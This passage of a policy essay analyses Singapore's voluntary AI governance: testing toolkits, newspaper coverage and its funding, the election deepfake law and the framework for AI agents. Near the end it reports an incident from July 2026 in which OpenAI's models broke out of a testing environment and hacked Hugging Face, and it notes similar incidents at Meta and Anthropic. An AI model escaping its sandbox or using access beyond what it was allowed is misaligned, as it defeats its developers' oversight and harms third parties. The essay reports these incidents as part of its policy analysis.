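The Foundation also began to involve outside testers. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* describes a project launched in February 2025 that paired organisations already using generative AI with specialist testing firms. By May it had matched 17 organisations with 16 testers. The Straits Times reported the organisers' finding that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the right tests to interpreting the results. This suggests that downloading a toolkit is only a small part of testing. IMDA drew on the pilot for a voluntary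 starter kit on testing generative AI applications, which is now the baseline for a follow-up programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox.

On 14 October 2026, IMDA announced a similar kit for AI agents. In the Straits Times article *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, Chee (2026) wrote that the kit followed reports of agents acting in unintended ways, and that it checks which tools an agent uses, what data it accesses and what decisions it makes. Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* describes a four-step method that begins with identifying the risks and designing tests for them.

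On the same day, IMDA announced an accreditation programme for AI testing firms. The programme could do more than another toolkit to fix the weakness of self-testing, because it would give customers some assurance that an outside tester was competent. Companies can still choose to test their own systems.

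## How did the coverage present voluntary governance, and has that account held up?

The Straits Times reported in 2022 that AI Verify was voluntary, but in some later reports on Singapore's AI initiatives it didn't say whether companies had to comply.

The clearest case is the paper's January 2026 report on a new framework for AI agents, which survives as a reprint in The Star, *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026), with no reporter named. The report lists what organisations "should" do and says the framework sets out the government's expectations. The government also hoped to make foreign providers aware of what they "should abide by" when serving clients in Singapore. The report never says that a company may ignore the framework without penalty, so a reader who didn't know the earlier frameworks could have mistaken this one for law.

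### Whom four reports quoted

Four of the paper's news reports, from 2022 to 2026, allow a rough comparison:

| Report | Main people quoted | How it describes what companies must do | Critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, AI Verify pilot (no reporter named) | Teo; Brad Smith of Microsoft | Use is voluntary, and companies assess themselves | None |
| June 2023, AI Verify Foundation (Osmond Chia) | Teo; Elham Tabassi of NIST; Kathy Baxter of Salesforce | The toolkit is available to all companies | None |
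| January 2026, framework for AI agents (no reporter named) | Teo | Organisations "should" take certain steps | None |
| 17 September 2026, aviation comparison (Lee Li Ying) | Teo; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher | The frameworks are "reference guides" | Of AI companies, not of Singapore's approach |

Teo appears in all four reports. Two quote someone from a technology company on Singapore's own initiatives, and both companies were involved in AI Verify. The first three quote no academics, civil society groups or critics.

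The January 2026 report doesn't compare Singapore with any other country. Lee Li Ying reported Teo's remarks alongside the American debate over whether to slow AI development, an idea President Trump had rejected. That background explains why Teo was speaking but does little to compare the two countries' laws.

Four reports are too few to characterise a newspaper's coverage. None of them includes a critic of Singapore's approach, but finding one more report that did would lower the share without a critic to four in five. The selection isn't random either. The 2022 report survives because the Economic Development Board republished it, and an agency that attracts foreign investors has little reason to republish hostile articles. The paper clearly published more on AI risk, since Lee Li Ying's report links to a commentary on why nobody wants to lead a slowdown and to a report in which industry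 figures call for audits of AI.

The opinion pages also carried comparisons that the launch reports didn't. Yeong (2024), in *Singapore's twin engine approach to AI regulation*, started from the European Union's AI Act, which had just come into force, and sorted the world's AI laws into three types. He argued that Singapore gave equal weight to AI adoption and consumer protection. He was not an outsider, however, as he had been a deputy commissioner at PDPC.

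### Tham's one known statement on AI

None of the four reports carries Tham's byline, so they don't show how she would present AI governance. Judging her colleagues' reports against her kill-switch column would also be unfair, because a columnist has room to compare eight banks and propose a remedy, while a reporter covering a launch usually has only an afternoon to write. There is no known AI commentary by Tham from 2023 to 2026, though the newspaper's archive may contain some.

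Tham's only known remarks on AI come from a panel on AI and the creative industries at TechLaw.Fest in September 2024. *New AI service to help lawyers go through 15,000 judgments* (Chia, 2024) reported that developers at The Straits Times were experimenting with a model to help reporters with research. They had designed it to refer to the paper's archive so that it wouldn't plagiarise other publications or repeat their mistakes. "We do not let it go out to grab stuff from the internet," Tham said, because that would affect accuracy, and there was "no compromise" on that.

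Here an organisation is limiting its own AI system though no law requires it to, which is roughly what the Model Framework is meant to encourage. But a newspaper has a strong reason to be careful, since it publishes any mistake under its own name. A lender whose model wrongly refuses applicants suffers much less from the mistake. Tham was describing what a newsroom needs, so we can't tell from her remark whether she would trust other companies to restrain themselves.

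### Who owns and funds the paper

The Straits Times belongs to SPH Media, whose parent, SPH Media Trust, is a not-for-profit company limited by guarantee. The trust took over the newspapers in December 2021 from Singapore Press Holdings, a listed company. In February 2022 the government said it would give the trust up to $180 million a year for five years.

The money came through the Ministry of Communications and Information, now the Ministry of Digital Development and Information. IMDA is a statutory board under the same ministry. Teo, whom the paper quoted most often on AI governance, headed the ministry at the time of all four reports.

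The existence of the funding doesn't show that it shaped any particular story. That would take evidence about the story itself, such as an editor removing a critic's quotation after a call from the ministry. The Business Times relied just as heavily on official sources in January 2019, when its owner was still a listed company and this funding didn't exist, which suggests that the funding isn't the whole explanation. The government had other influence then, because the press law required ministerial approval for holders of a newspaper company's management shares. Many launch stories may have relied on official sources simply because the official release was ready, the minister was available, and the deadline was the same day.

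### The case for waiting

At Davos in January 2025, a Bloomberg presenter suggested that Singapore was "pretty relaxed" about regulating AI. Gan Kim Yong, the deputy prime minister, replied that the country had "an elaborate code of conduct" and used "a very light touch in terms of regulation" so that it could adapt as the technology changed. *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?* (Harjani, 2025) opens with this exchange. *Governing AI*, from the Civil Service College, which trains government officials, makes a similar case. It says Singapore may never reach "a final landing zone" and will keep reviewing its frameworks.

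*Governing intelligence* (Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde, 2025) explains the reasoning more fully. A general AI law has to define AI, which is hard to do precisely, and the EU's long struggle over its AI Act shows how difficult the rest of the legislation can be. Singapore is also a small country that imports much of its technology. The United States, the EU and China regulate AI differently, so a strict law in Singapore could easily clash with at least one of their approaches. In mid-2023, officials said they wanted to learn from industry how it was using AI before deciding what kind of regulation might be necessary.

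Companies that ignore the Model Framework still have legal duties. If an AI system injures people, damages their property or loses them money, they can sue for negligence, for breach of contract or under statutes such as the Sale of Goods Act. The data protection law limits what companies may do with personal data. Other statutes, including the Road Traffic Act and the Health Products Act, cover some uses of AI.

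Allen and colleagues call Singapore's approach "quasi-regulation", meaning that the government influences businesses without making formal rules. They point out that Singapore can pass laws quickly when it thinks it needs them. This probably makes voluntary guidance work better there than it would elsewhere, because companies have some reason to follow it if they expect widespread neglect to lead to a law. Countries with slower or more divided legislatures might copy the guidance and benefit less.

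Adoption isn't always voluntary. Tech for Good Institute's *Assurance as Infrastructure* notes that in some regulated sectors, and under some procurement rules and contracts, firms must show how they tested their AI. If a bank or government agency demands test results from its suppliers, a supplier that refuses loses the business.

### The case against

Suing a company usually helps only after the harm has happened. Allen and colleagues note that Singapore has no product liability laws, which in many countries let injured people claim without proving that the manufacturer was careless. In Singapore they would usually have to prove carelessness or a broken contract, and the company would hold most of the evidence. The government's 2024 framework for generative AI raised the idea of no-fault insurance as a safety net, so its drafters seem to have seen the same gap.

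Allen and colleagues are broadly sympathetic to Singapore's approach, but they doubt it provides enough accountability over the long term, especially as generative AI brings new risks of misinformation and threats to privacy. They suggest that Singapore could add stronger accountability measures and still collaborate with industry.

Harjani also thinks it is unclear whether existing laws and voluntary guidelines are enough. He worries most specifically about deliberate attacks. Discussions of AI governance have focused much more on accidental harm, such as bias in a model's design or training, than on people who set out to fool an AI system, such as one that steers a car or uses facial recognition to control a door. These attacks are hard to detect, and defences are still weak. Voluntary guidance seems particularly poorly suited to this problem, because attackers won't follow it and a company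 that hasn't noticed an attack may sincerely report that its system works.

Harjani's other example is jobs. In February 2025, DBS said it would cut about 4,000 temporary and contract roles over three years as it brought AI into its operations, while creating about 1,000 AI-related jobs. DBS was an early adopter of the Model Framework, which doesn't cover employment, so a company can follow it fully and still make the job cuts that many workers fear most from AI.

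The objection about who writes the standards is harder to settle, because companies that sell generative AI helped lead a body that helped write the guidance on it. According to Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023), IMDA first developed the toolkit in consultation with companies. Google, Microsoft and IBM now help direct the Foundation, which Allen and colleagues say played "a pivotal role" in developing the framework for generative AI.

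The government can reply that these companies understand the technology best, that IMDA takes part alongside them, and that outsiders can comment on drafts. The Straits Times' *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reported that anyone could email comments on the draft starter kit for testing generative AI applications.

A consumer group has much less influence when it comments on a draft than when it sits on the body that writes it. Still, there is no public evidence that a company got a particular requirement weakened. The closest thing is PDPC's softer wording in 2020, and it is unclear who wanted that change.

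### Generative AI and election advertising in 2024

IMDA and the Foundation released a draft framework for generative AI in January 2024 and the final version in May, eighteen months after the launch of ChatGPT. It covers nine areas, including accountability, data, security, incident reporting and content provenance (ways of showing where content came from). It is voluntary, like the Model Framework.

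The speed supports the government's case, although moving quickly is easier when nobody has to comply. The final text was out before the EU's AI Act came into force, and the EU had struggled to fit general-purpose models into a law it had designed for systems with specific purposes. But Allen and colleagues point out that the Model Framework claimed to apply to any technology, and that the need for a separate document on generative AI undermines that claim.

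Abdullah's *S'pore launches new governance framework for generative AI*, in The Straits Times, deals partly with Singapore's standing abroad. Heng Swee Keat, then deputy prime minister, said that Singapore had led work on a regional guide to AI governance and was preparing a handbook with Rwanda for small states. Other governments' interest in the guidance is some evidence that it is useful, but it doesn't show whether companies in Singapore follow it.

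The government chose legislation over voluntary guidance for elections. In October 2024, Parliament passed the Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act, about five weeks after Teo's ministry introduced it. The law bans online election advertising that realistically shows candidates saying or doing things they didn't. It applies from the day the government formally calls the election until polls close, and it covers manipulation with ordinary editing software as well as AI. Individuals who disobey an order to take down such advertising face a fine of up to $1,000, a year in jail or both, and a social media company can be fined up to $1 million. The law was in place for the general election of May 2025.

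This fits the government's account fairly well. The government had a specific harm to address, a definition that didn't depend on defining AI, and a deadline, and it legislated quickly. Allen and colleagues had thought any new law would probably target a particular problem such as misinformation, and this one did. It also shows where voluntary guidance stops being useful, since someone who fakes a candidate's speech to win votes won't follow it. The law is weaker evidence about lenders or hospitals, which mostly don't intend harm and might well follow good advice.

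### The framework for AI agents

At Davos on 22 January 2026, Teo announced the framework for AI agents. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* (2026) lists its four steps: assess the risks and limit what agents can do, keep people accountable at critical points, apply technical controls throughout an agent's life, and inform and train users.

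The Straits Times' report, as reprinted in The Star, gives examples of these. A coding assistant may not need a web search tool, so the company shouldn't give it one. A person should approve irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data, and may also need to step in when an agent makes an unusual choice, such as a delivery route twice as long as its median distance.

Teo conceded that the framework was "still not as fully fleshed out as we would like it to be", but thought it better to state some expectations while companies were still designing their agents. That's a good argument for publishing early but a weaker one for keeping the guidance voluntary, because a government can also issue an early rule and revise it.

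Seven months later, The Straits Times published *A 'human in the loop' isn't enough* (2026), a commentary by Roy Ka-Wei Lee, an AI researcher, and Brian Lim, who runs a company called Wisma AI. Tham didn't write it, so it isn't evidence of her views. Lee and Lim argue that an employee may really review ten AI decisions a day but can't review 10,000. They add that someone who gets hundreds of approval requests a day will eventually click "approve" without thinking.

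They conclude that people should approve only some of an AI's actions. An AI assistant might spend $20 on stationery without asking, but should ask before spending $20,000. For faster systems, they want people to control the conditions in which the AI operates. Nobody can approve every turn a driverless car makes, but people can decide where it may drive, how to test it and what happens when it fails. Hospital staff need practice at stopping an AI that behaves unexpectedly, and the hospital should be able to take it offline, send its cases back to clinicians and review its recent decisions before restarting it.

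The commentary credits IMDA's framework with recognising part of the problem. Its criticism concerns what counts as good oversight, and it contains no call for penalties or inspections. The criticism still matters for a voluntary scheme, because a company could truthfully report that a person approves its agent's important actions even if that person has no time to review them.

The commentary opens with an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Lee Li Ying lists similar incidents at Meta and Anthropic. These incidents show that the risks the framework describes are real, but they are a poor test of Singapore's choice between guidance and law. A binding version in Singapore might not have prevented any of them. All three developers are American, and the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened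 during the companies' own tests, whereas the framework mainly addresses organisations that use agents.

### Teo's aviation comparison

On 17 September 2026, Teo wrote on LinkedIn that people trust flying because thousands of standards and regulations cover how companies build and service aircraft and how authorities manage airports and airspace. Without them, she said, neither passengers nor crew would board. "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI," she wrote.

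The headline and summary made this sound a little firmer than it was. Lee Li Ying's opening sentence says that AI "may eventually need" such a regime. The headline keeps "may" but drops "eventually", and the AI-generated summary above the article drops both, reporting that Teo said AI "needs a safety regime like civil aviation". For now, Teo proposed research, better testing, practical guidance for organisations and cooperation with other countries, none of which puts a new legal duty on companies.

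Her remark is still significant because she is the minister responsible for the voluntary frameworks. It doesn't reverse the policy, because Iswaran had said in 2019 that working with industry might eventually lead to rules. But the comparison with aviation sets a demanding standard, since regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers and can ground it if it turns out to be unsafe. AI Verify has no pass mark, so Singapore would first have to decide how well an AI system must perform, probably industry by industry. The testing work that Teo listed could help with that, and the accreditation programme that IMDA announced in October could supply people to check the systems.
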